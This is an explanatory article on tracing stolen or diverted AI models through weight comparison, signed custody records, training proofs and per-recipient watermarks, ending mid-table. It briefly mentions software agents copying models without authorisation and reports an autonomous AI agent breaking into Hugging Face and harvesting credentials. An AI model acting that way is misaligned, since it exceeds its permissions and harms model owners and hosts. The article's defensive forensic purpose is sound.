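# Tracing whether an AI system was stolen or diverted: provenance and chain of custody

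## What counts as a stolen or diverted AI system

The provenance of an AI model is who made it, from what, and in which steps. Investigators try to establish it when a developer suspects that somebody has copied its model, used it beyond what a licence allowed, or built a rival product out of it. They draw on computer security, statistics and law. They also borrow the idea of a chain of custody from criminal investigation, where it means an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. This record is harder to keep for a model than for a painting, because copying a model leaves the original in place and produces an exact duplicate, which its holder can then train further until almost none of the numbers in the two files match.

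People tend to use the word "theft" too broadly for these cases. In one well-known leak, the file came from a customer who held it lawfully, and in another incident no file seems to have moved at all. Where the first access was lawful, the more exact term is "diversion", which means using or transferring a model beyond what its holder had permission to do.

### What a model consists of

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has four parts. The weights are billions of learned numbers that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. The configuration describes the architecture, meaning the number of layers of weights, their width and how they connect. The code trains the model and later runs it. The training data are the text and other material the weights were learned from.

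These parts differ greatly in size and in how many people handle them. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, notes that an architecture is compact enough for an engineer to carry out of the building in her head. Far more people need to know the architecture than need a copy of the weights, because most employees who use the weights could work through an interface that returns answers without releasing the file. Training data often come from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a developer seldom has sole control of them.

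Tracing concentrates on the weights because whoever holds them can run the model with little else. According to RAND, a thief would also need only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

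Know-how can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is held in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Toner gives the example of an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. A rival that learns a training method this way and trains its own model ends up with weights unrelated to the victim's. Comparing the two models will not expose the theft, so an investigator has to look in emails and employment histories instead.

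### From random numbers to first activation

A program first fills an AI model's weights with random values (the random initialisation), and training then adjusts them step by step to improve the model's predictions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from separate random values, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Before training starts, the weights are not worth taking, but someone could still take the code, plans and data, some of which outside suppliers can access. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers, and Toner judged that much of it would be usable for training advanced models.

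Most developers keep the next stages private. The Allen Institute for AI published them for its Olmo 3 models, along with the data, the code, the logs and every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the timetable for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights:

- Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text in bulk, covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and a further 35 on 1,024.
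- Midtraining used smaller and more carefully chosen data. The team ran it twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the results.
- A stage of about one day taught the model to handle long documents, which brought the total so far to roughly 47 days.
- Post-training took about nine days more. The team fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained the existing weights further, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding good ones.

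This history would complicate an investigation. The merge combined two parent models into the finished one. The team also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, producing many nearly identical models, and a copy could come from any of them. A thief could also take a checkpoint before training ended. One from the last day of base training would already contain the results of 47 of the 56 days' work. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

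During these weeks, the people with access are the project's researchers, the machines' administrators and, if the developer rents its computers, the cloud host, whose hardware holds every checkpoint. RAND advises keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. It also recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware that protects the weights even while a processor is working on them, but concedes that this is harder to implement than the other measures.

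First activation is the first time anyone runs the trained model for use, and is the closest engineering equivalent to what people loosely call an AI's awakening. The date is partly a matter of convention, because developers run checkpoints for testing throughout training. More outsiders become involved around this point. Contractors test the model, and cloud hosts may hold further copies in order to serve it. Early customers usually send and receive text through an application programming interface, or API, though some receive the weights themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, estimated to Fortune (2026) that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access to it. Lindner was estimating from outside, and people who use a model through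 an interface do not receive its weights. Even so, an inquiry that began with everyone who had access would have to consider a very large number of people.

### Five cases and the traces they leave

The plainest case is the copying of a model's weights. Sending three terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes nearly seven hours, so the source's logs may show an account reading a very large file and sending it elsewhere. The suspect model's weights also carry evidence, much of which survives alteration. A model made by altering another model's weights is called a derived model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) names further training and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save space, as ways of making one. A weight comparison in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguished fine-tuned, pruned (trimmed) and quantised descendants from independently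 trained models. If the suspect model's owner offers it only through an API, the investigator cannot examine the weights and has to work from the model's answers.

Using an open model in breach of its licence produces the same match in the weights. The developer has published the weights for anyone to download, on conditions that might restrict commercial use or require credit. Nobody broke in, so the developer's security logs contain no record of an intrusion. The evidence is the licence text, the match, and what the suspect model's maker has said about the model and done with it.

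Unauthorised access without copying leaves no suspect model to test. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was looking into unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, and had so far detected no compromise of its own systems. A worker at a contractor used their own access to reach the model and then let colleagues in, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Neither outlet reports that anyone copied the model's weights. The evidence in such a case is account records and usage logs, and a vendor may hold the most useful ones.

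In distillation, someone sends a source model many questions and uses its answers to train a new model. Toner stresses that developers routinely do this with their own models, that academics do it with other people's, and that it cannot copy a whole model, because the outputs are only one part of a longer training process. When American developers accused Chinese firms of distillation in 2026, they alleged a breach of their terms of service. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it is independent of the source model by Zhu and colleagues' definition, and comparing the two models' weights should show no link. Traces remain in the source model's query records and in the new model's behaviour.

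Finally, software agents that run on a model may copy or move it without authorisation. This leaves the same traces as other copying, except that the account that made the transfer belongs to a program.

### Four questions

Investigators call the model that someone allegedly took the source model, and the one they test for descent from it the suspect model. An inquiry has to answer four questions about the pair:

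1. Does the suspect descend from the source?
2. If so, from which copy, or from which stage of training?
3. By whose act did that copy reach the suspect's maker?
4. What permission did that act, or the later use, lack?

Whether one system descends from another is the only purely technical question. Identifying the copy it came from and the person responsible depends mostly on records the developer kept beforehand, ideally signed, and on any marks the developer put into individual copies. Contracts and licences determine whether the use was permitted, and a court decides whether a lack of permission amounts to theft.

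Showing that one model descends from another does not show whether it was stolen or diverted. In an invented example, a firm called Alder trains a model, publishes an early checkpoint under an open licence, lends a finished copy to a hospital for a trial, and keeps everything else on rented servers. A year later a firm called Birch sells a model whose weights plainly descend from Alder's. A test for descent would be positive whichever copy Birch started from. If Birch started from the published checkpoint and kept to the licence, nobody did anything wrong. If it started from the hospital's copy, perhaps a hospital employee posted the file online and Birch downloaded it believing it was free to use. If it started from a checkpoint that should never have left the rented servers, suspicion falls on Alder's staff, the host's staff or an intruder.

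In January 2024, a model called Miqu-70B appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was a quantised copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and it carried a watermark, a signal Mistral had added deliberately. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from Llama 2-70B. Taken alone, their result points to Meta, which had openly released Llama 2 for others to build on. We know from Mensch, and could not have learned from the comparison, that the lost model was Mistral's and that a customer's employee leaked it. A comparison may not even show which model descends from the other. *Training Leaves Traces* states that its score establishes neither ownership nor which of two models came first.

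An AI system's descent from another can also break a rule set by someone other than the source's owner. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud from a government-led contest to build a national AI model, as The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver had used open-source encoders, components that convert video and sound into a form a language model can process. No licence prohibited this, but the contest required each team to train its model from newly initialised weights. At least part of Naver's system therefore descended from an existing model without the ministry's permission.

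### Innocent reasons for a resemblance

*AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a method of comparing models, warns that mistakenly finding that one model descends from another could lead to legal accusations against legitimate developers. It calls for human review alongside the test. Anyone making an accusation should first rule out three rival explanations.

The most common worry with tests of behaviour is that two models trained on the same public text may answer alike and make the same mistakes. Investigators therefore run the same test on control models known to be unrelated to the source, to see how much similarity arises without copying. Comparisons of weights are less prone to this problem, and Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to work regardless of the training data.

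Similarity from a common ancestor is harder to dismiss, because the models really are related. Two companies can fine-tune the same open model and end up with matching products, though neither took anything from the other. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models, including 12 fine-tunes of Llama 2. Those 12 form 66 pairs, so most of the study's 69 related pairs must have been siblings of this kind. The test correctly flagged them all as related, but an investigator who took "related" to mean that one model was copied from the other would have been wrong about most of them.

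The remaining possibility is independent development along similar lines. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the startup Psionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model by the South Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by China's Zhipu AI. He based the allegation partly on similarities between the models' LayerNorm weights, a very small set of numbers that keeps signals inside the network within a steady range. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day by disclosing training logs and checkpoints. Kim argued that Ko's measure compares only the direction of two lists of numbers and gives high scores for LayerNorm weights even in unrelated models. This is plausible, since LayerNorm weights usually start from the same value in every model.

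Kim's other figures are less persuasive. Because LayerNorm makes up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, he concluded that the remaining 99.9996 per cent was completely different, but comparing LayerNorm doesn't test the rest. He also put the overlap between the two models' vocabularies at 41 per cent, which is 80,000 shared entries out of Upstage's 196,000. Measured against the other model's 150,000 entries, the overlap is 53 per cent, still below the 70 per cent he gave as normal within a family. The logs and checkpoints are better evidence than either figure because they can show that the model developed from its own random starting weights. Upstage was in the same contest as Naver, and two weeks later the ministry let it through to the second round, after ten outside specialists had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs.

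## Keeping records that can prove a model's origin

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer whose model turned up at Birch, wants to show which copy Birch started from. It will need records made before it suspected anything. A spreadsheet of deliveries and a folder of training logs would help a little, but anyone able to edit them could have rewritten them after the dispute began. With cryptography, Alder can tie a record to the exact contents of a file, a named signer and a date, so that any later change shows up.

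### Hashing and signing the files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. A tiny change in the file gives a completely different hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

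The same thing happens when one weight out of 32 billion changes in its last digit, so comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. If a file on the internet has the same hash as Alder's checkpoint, it is an exact copy, and no statistics are needed. If the hashes differ, the files could be unrelated, or one could be the other after a few seconds of fine-tuning. Quantising a model or saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a thief can defeat the comparison with little effort.

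A model normally consists of several files, and a signature should cover all of them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. With Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the format, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
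2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. It signs the whole manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
4. Sigstore enters the signing in a public log.
5. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher.

The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but then they have to keep it safe for years. With Sigstore, the signer can instead log in with an ordinary account and receive a short-lived certificate, so the signature is tied to that account rather than to a long-lived key.

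The last step is easy to get wrong. In notes to a change in the signing code, Maruseac warned that some programs might check only whether each file's hash appears somewhere in the list. This check can miss a deleted file or two files whose names have been swapped.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and it claims to be the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described a system at Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signed models automatically as their makers uploaded them, but it was still a prototype in July 2025.

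NVIDIA's system signs a model only just before publication, and Kaggle's only at upload. OpenSSF recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later use. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, trained for 56 days. If someone had taken a checkpoint on day 47, a signature made on publication day would not help an investigator identify it.

A signature also identifies whoever signed the files, who may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's page shows its "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is proper because NVIDIA is vouching for the copy it distributes. But a thief could also sign a stolen model with a valid key, and the signature would pass every check. If the developer and the thief have both signed the same files, the dates in the public log show who signed first, which helps the developer only if it signed before losing the model.

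### Attestations and a sample custody record

An attestation is a signed statement about how, where or from what somebody made a file. In the usual format, which comes from a project called in-toto, each statement has a subject that identifies a file by its hash and a predicate that contains the claim about the file. According to the package description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing tool's signatures contain an in-toto statement whose subjects are the model's file paths and hashes.

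Other predicates can record more of the model's history. A developer who posts on GitHub as ralphbean explains how they complement the model signature, which shows that the files are intact and who signed them. A provenance attestation, in a format from the software-security project SLSA, describes how someone built the model. A bill of materials lists what went into it, including training datasets, software and any earlier model it started from.

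Provenance attestations are most useful in a chain. If each one gives the hashes of its inputs and output, an investigator can work backwards from the finished model by matching each input to the earlier step that produced it. For Olmo 3, the attestation for the merge would list two parent checkpoints, and each parent would have its own attestation pointing back to pretraining.

A bill of materials would have been useful in the South Korean contest, where Naver lost its place over its use of ready-made encoders. An entry for each encoder would have alerted the ministry to the issue at the start. But the developer compiles the list and can leave out anything it wants to hide. The tools were also at an early stage in 2025. OpenSSF was still planning to generate AI bills of materials automatically, and Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add training data sources and hardware details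 to the signature format.

In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a second post by the same developer, a model passes from its original training to the sharing site Hugging Face and on to a corporate user, collecting attestations on the way. A record of the same sort for Alder's hospital trial could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Date | Event | Inputs | Resulting file | Signer |
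|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Training program saves the checkpoint at step 120,000 | Previous checkpoint 19d4, data list 5b07, code 88e2 | 7c1e | Alder's training team |
| 3 March | Host receives the checkpoint and checks its hash | 7c1e | 7c1e | Host |
| 10 March | Alder quantises the checkpoint for the trial | 7c1e | e930 | Alder's release team |
| 11 March | Alder sends the copy, for use until 11 June | e930 | e930 | Alder's release team |
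| 11 March | Hospital receives the copy and checks its hash | e930 | e930 | Hospital |
| 11 June | Hospital states that it has deleted the copy | e930 | None | Hospital |

If an unaltered file with the hash e930 appears online, the leak happened after Alder quantised the model, and the investigator would begin with the hospital and the release team. If the file has the hash 7c1e, the hospital never received it, and the investigator would turn to the host and the training team. If Alder had sent the same file to twenty hospitals, every copy would have the same hash, and the investigator could tell them apart only if each copy carried a separate mark.

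If somebody has altered the leaked file, its hash won't match any in the record, but the investigator can still use the record to find which saved checkpoints to compare with the suspect's weights. The last row is the weakest because the hospital can sign a statement that it deleted its copy, but no hash can prove that it didn't keep another.

### Proving who trained the model

The first row of that record depends on Alder's own claim that it trained the checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a developer support this claim with the history of the training run, because a thief with only the final weights doesn't have that history.

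The developer saves the weights every *k* training steps. It also records which data it used at each step and in what order, hashes of those data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and has it timestamped or publishes it in a public ledger. In a dispute, the verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the same data, and compares the resulting weights *W*′ with the developer's next checkpoint *W*. Those steps pass if the distance between the two, *d*(*W*, *W*′), is at most a tolerance δ.

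The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums between thousands of parallel units, and the order can vary. Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these differences grow in a small image classifier, taking the distance between two separately trained models as 1. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, and repeating the whole run gave 0.955. An honest developer would fail a test of the full run, so a verifier has to check short stretches.

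A thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. To prevent this, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. The image classifier failed this test after about seven steps of training, when it was still barely better than guessing. A developer who did start from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too. Mistral, for example, would have needed a proof from Meta for Llama 2, the model Miqu was built from.

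Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a history would take at least as much computation as training the model. Another team soon described a forgery that took less, and then all seven of the original researchers joined in a more damaging attack on their own method. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the other team's forgery worked only when the verifier chose loose settings, whereas their own worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. They exploited the tolerance, which leaves room for false steps. They also exploited the fact that the verifier saves effort by re-running only the stretches with the largest changes in the weights, because a forger can influence which stretches those are. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust check without a better understanding of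 how training works, and suggested making developers commit to parts of the record in advance.

A forged history does less damage in a theft case if the real developer filed its record with an outside party before the leak. A forger might still produce a second history that passes the test, but it would carry a later date. A developer that kept its history on its own servers until the dispute would have no outside record of the earlier date.

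*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) applies the idea of advance commitment to a harder problem: proving what data a developer used. The developer commits beforehand to a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. This fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger cannot search for convenient ones afterwards.

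They also found that a language model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. They measured this by taking the model's average error on text outside the training set and subtracting its error on a given training item. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to one billion weights, the difference peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the item and then faded. If a developer invents a checkpoint, or skips much of the data it claims to have used, the peaks will be missing or too small. (The same trace of training order can serve as evidence when an investigator can only query a model.)

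Choi and colleagues put the extra computation at as little as 1.3 per cent of the original. They did not claim that the method was provably robust, and accepted that it would miss a change to only a few items. They also assumed that the developer could trust a verifier with its weights and training data, but a company that has just lost a model is likely to be reluctant to share them.

### Exact replay and signed training logs

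In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (September 2026) presented a way to do without the tolerance. Their employer, Gensyn, trained a model of 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. The software fixes the order of additions in every sum, even across processors from different makers. It derives each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines take part. A single computer can then repeat, one after another, the calculations that 48 graphics processors did in parallel, and compare the result with a published hash.

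With exact replay, the tolerance δ is zero, so a forger can no longer hide false steps within it. The verifier also doesn't have to rely on checking the largest updates, because volunteers can divide the 80,957 steps among themselves and check the whole run, though this will take many volunteers.

Donaghy and colleagues say the method is about five times slower than ordinary training, but that figure excludes the time spent hashing the model's state at every step. With hashing on, as in the actual run, their cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for standard software on the same machines, a 6.7-fold slowdown. Even a fivefold slowdown would have stretched Olmo 3's 56 days of training to more than nine months. Because Gensyn published the data, checkpoints and hashes, anyone can now present the complete history. Replaying it proves how the model was made, but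 only the publication date links it to Gensyn.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a compromise with much less overhead. At every step, a program on the trainer's computer records a compact summary of the weights, along with hashes of the data and of the training program's other internal state. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed. It then picks steps at random and re-runs them. In tests on models of up to two billion weights, this lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. Re-running 1 per cent of steps was enough to catch nearly all cases where a trainer had swapped, added or left out enough data to matter.

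Random checks are better at catching widespread cheating than a single false step. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being re-run, the chance that 500 false steps will all go undetected is less than 1 per cent, but the chance that a single one will is 99 per cent. A thief might need only one, because they could start an honest-looking run and replace its weights with stolen ones in a single update. A verifier in a theft case would be wise to re-run the largest updates as well as a random sample, combining Jia and colleagues' rule with Liu and Sharma's.

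Some researchers hope to avoid showing the verifier anything confidential by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. These proofs require a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second to prove one update of a model with ten million weights, and the larger Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs of the full computation as generally unscalable for large language models and instead offers a proof of which dataset a model came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) focuses on fine-tuning, which has far fewer steps to prove.

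### Records that an insider can falsify

All these records depend on someone at the developer, who might be the person who took the model. Suppose an engineer at Alder copies a checkpoint and sells it to Birch. If she has access to the signing key, she can leave the transfer out of the custody record, or add a false entry with a valid signature, recording that the hospital received the file.

An outside timestamp would make it possible to detect whether she changed the records later. Every evening, Alder could send a hash of that day's records to a public log. The hash would not reveal their contents, but it would no longer match if she rewrote them a month later. The same precaution would strengthen training logs like those Upstage disclosed the day after its accuser went public, because a hash published during training would show that the company had not prepared the logs in response to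 the accusation. But a timestamp cannot stop her from writing a false entry on the day itself or reveal a transfer she never recorded.

This is why the sample record has several signers. To fake a delivery to the hospital, the engineer would need the hospital's signature on the receipt. Alder can apply the same principle internally by putting different people in charge of the training runs, the signing keys and the logs. In the Kaggle prototype, access controls determine which users can sign on an organisation's behalf. Separating duties fails if two of these people work together, or if one administrator fully controls all the machines, which may well be true in a small company.

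Hardware attestation automates part of the record-keeping. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a hash of the program it is running. An engineer can't produce that signature herself, and if she alters the training program, its hash will change. However, the signature doesn't show that the training data matched their description, or that nobody copied the checkpoint after it left the protected hardware. Anyone relying on the signature also has to trust the manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the key.

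Liu and Sharma's faster version uses a software substitute, a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own computer. They state that they assume the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify it. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard of academic models, which they built it for. It is much harder to justify in a dispute over a valuable model, where the trainer may be the suspect and has a strong reason to take the program apart.

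An intruder who steals the right credentials has the same powers as an insider. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications, and that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second statement is stronger, because verifying a file means comparing it with something known to be good, while a custodian who finds no evidence of tampering may not have had the means to look. Hugging Face did not explain how it had checked the models.

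To verify a hosted model after a break-in with stolen credentials, a custodian needs a hash of every file, recorded before the intrusion and stored where those credentials gave no access. Otherwise the intruder could have replaced both a file and its hash. A signature from the model's developer, made with a key the host never held, is better still, because the intruder could not have signed a replacement file. The custodian also needs a list of the files and versions that should exist, so that it can detect deletions.

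Even a complete hash check detects only changes. If an intruder copies a private model without altering it, every hash will still match, and the custodian will have to look for evidence of the theft in its access logs. When Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

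## Marking copies so that a leak identifies its source

To trace a leak to one of twenty hospitals, Alder would have to make each copy slightly different before sending it, in a way the hospital doesn't notice and can't easily undo. This added signal is called a watermark. Many papers call it a fingerprint, but that word is more useful for features of a model that nobody added. A developer can write a code into the weights, teach the model fixed answers to secret prompts, or plant unusual items in the training data.

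### A code in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) set out the basic method. The developer picks a layer of the network and makes a secret key, a table of numbers with one row for each bit of the code. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0.

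Suppose the layer has three weights, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.25, and the key has the rows (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). The totals are 0.15 and 0.05, so the code is 11. If the third weight drops to 0.15, the totals become 0.25 and −0.05, and the code becomes 10. In practice, an extra penalty during training pushes the weights towards values that give the right bits. The 2017 experiments found no loss of performance on the model's original task, probably because a large network has many equally good sets of weights and the penalty only has to steer training towards one of them. Each bit depends on all the weights in the layer, and *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) rates the method's resistance to pruning as good.

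An investigator needs the key and the suspect model's weights to read such a code. The method is also too expensive for marking many copies of a large model, since each code needs its own training run.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found a way to mark thousands of copies after training only once. They work with models in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each recipient has a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. For every value at every position, they train an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, making 64 in all. They mark a recipient's copy by adding the 16 adapters that spell its code to the base model. To read the code in a suspect copy, they subtract the base model's weights from the copy's and calculate how much of each adapter the difference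 contains. In intact copies, this amount was above 0.9998 for the adapters they had added and about 0.0001 for the rest.

Each position in the code also has a secret trigger phrase, which makes the router choose a different expert and slightly alters the model's answer. An investigator with only API access can therefore read the code from the answers, though less reliably. With 128 queries to each copy, Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from text alone.

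Marked copies kept 96.9 per cent of the base models' accuracy on average, but some losses were larger. Although the paper describes reading comprehension as largely stable, one of the five models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on the reading test, a drop large enough that paying customers might well complain.

### Secret prompts and planted text

The developer fine-tunes the model on secret pairs of prompts and answers, then later sends the prompts to a suspect model to check whether it gives the same answers. This requires only API access to the suspect model.

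Choosing the answers is the hard part. Unmarked models will also give the obvious answer, while random answers make the model learn absurd continuations of ordinary sentences, and learning hundreds of these damages it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers that are sensible but uncommon. They rank the possible next words by probability, set aside the most likely ones that together account for 80 per cent, and pick at random from the next three. In one of their examples, a sentence about proteins that "play a vital role" continues with "as enzymes in the body", where most models would probably continue with "in".

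Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, held 24,576 of these prompt-and-answer pairs without a significant drop in its scores on standard tests. An earlier design, which used natural prompts and random answers, began to do serious damage after 256 pairs. The new pairs lowered performance by about 5 per cent in some other models.

A developer needs many pairs partly because each may work only once: the suspect's operator may learn the prompt from the test and block it. A single match is also weak evidence, because the scheme picks one of three candidate answers at random and an unmarked model could have up to a one-in-three chance of giving the right one. If the chances are independent, an unmarked model would match ten out of ten by luck at most once in 59,049 tests.

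A third option is for the developer to plant a few invented texts in the training data, such as a story about a lighthouse with 413 steps. An investigator can later run a membership inference test, which checks whether the model assigns a text a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on that text. *EverTracer* (2025) applies this kind of test to stolen language models. It needs grey-box access, meaning access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which an API that returns only text doesn't supply.

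A few stories among trillions of tokens should barely affect the model's quality. But Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a particular text fades as training continues, so the stories may be hard to detect later. Planted text has an advantage over the other marks if a thief takes the training data instead of the weights. A new model trained from scratch on that data may learn the lighthouse story, but it won't contain a code hidden in the original weights. Text planted in the original training data ends up in every copy, so to tell recipients apart, the developer would have to fine-tune each copy on a different story.

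### A different mark for each recipient

To trace a leak, Alder needs a separate code for each recipient and a record of who received which code. For 10,000 recipients, the codes must be at least 14 bits long, since 13 bits give only 8,192 codes and 14 give 16,384.

But misreading a single bit of a 14-bit code can point to the wrong recipient. If Alder hands out 10,000 of the 16,384 codes at random, one wrong bit has about a 61 per cent chance of producing another recipient's code. If the investigator misreads 2 per cent of bits, all 14 will be right only 75 per cent of the time. Repeating each bit three times and taking the majority raises this to 98 per cent and needs 42 bits. Five repetitions raise it to 99.9 per cent and need 70.

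Liu and colleagues' code has 16 four-valued symbols, or 32 bits, which allows 4.3 billion combinations. With only 10,000 in use, a damaged code will nearly always match no recipient, so the investigator can look for the closest assigned code. When Liu and colleagues pruned a quarter of the experts in the marked layers, between 23 and 31 per cent of the symbols were wrong, but they still traced at least 90 per cent of copies to the right recipient.

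Secret prompts can also identify a recipient. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model together and each receives a working copy. The central server gives each party's copy its own trigger. Verification through an API succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, and marking the copies typically reduced performance by 1 to 2 per cent.

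The register needs the same protection as Alder's other custody records, because anyone who can rewrite it after a leak can blame any hospital. Alder could publish a hash of the register before it sends the copies out. Even then, a mark shows only whose copy leaked. Alder's release team made that copy and may have kept it, or an intruder may have taken it from the hospital.

Marks added at delivery are also missing from earlier versions, so a checkpoint stolen from the training servers contains no recipient's code. *BlackCATT* (2026), another study of federated learning, warns that a participant may deliberately leak a copy from an earlier round because its mark is weaker, even though it performs slightly worse.

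### What the Mistral watermark proved

Liu and colleagues cite the leak of Mistral's model as a reason for marking each recipient's copy. The public record doesn't show that such a mark identified the source of that leak.

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, VentureBeat reported. People suspected that the model was Mistral's before the company commented. The model used Mistral's prompt format, and one machine-learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". On 31 January, Mistral's head, Mensch, blamed a customer's employee for the leak in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He called the file "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model".

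He said nothing more about the watermark, such as what kind it was, whether each customer's copy had a different one, or whether anyone at Mistral had read it in the leaked file. If every copy had the same mark, it could have confirmed that the model was Mistral's but not which customer had leaked it. A different mark for each customer could have led Mistral to the company, but Mistral would probably have needed something else, such as the customer's access records or a confession, to identify the employee.

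The case also isn't good evidence that watermarks survive quantisation, because Mensch didn't say whether the leaker quantised the model or received it already quantised.

### Recipients who combine their copies

Two recipients can find parts of their marks by comparing copies, because the weights differ only where the marks do. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) describes this problem for software, documents, music and video. Suppose recipients 5 and 6 have the binary codes 101 and 110. The first digit is the same in both copies, so they can't tell that it is part of a mark. But they can mix the other two digits to produce 100 or 111, which belong to recipients 4 and 7.

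*Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) showed that when several people average their marked sound recordings, the result can carry a mark assigned to someone outside the group.

Boneh and Shaw designed codes that make it unlikely that an innocent person gets the blame. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example for four recipients:

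| Recipient | Code |
|---|---|
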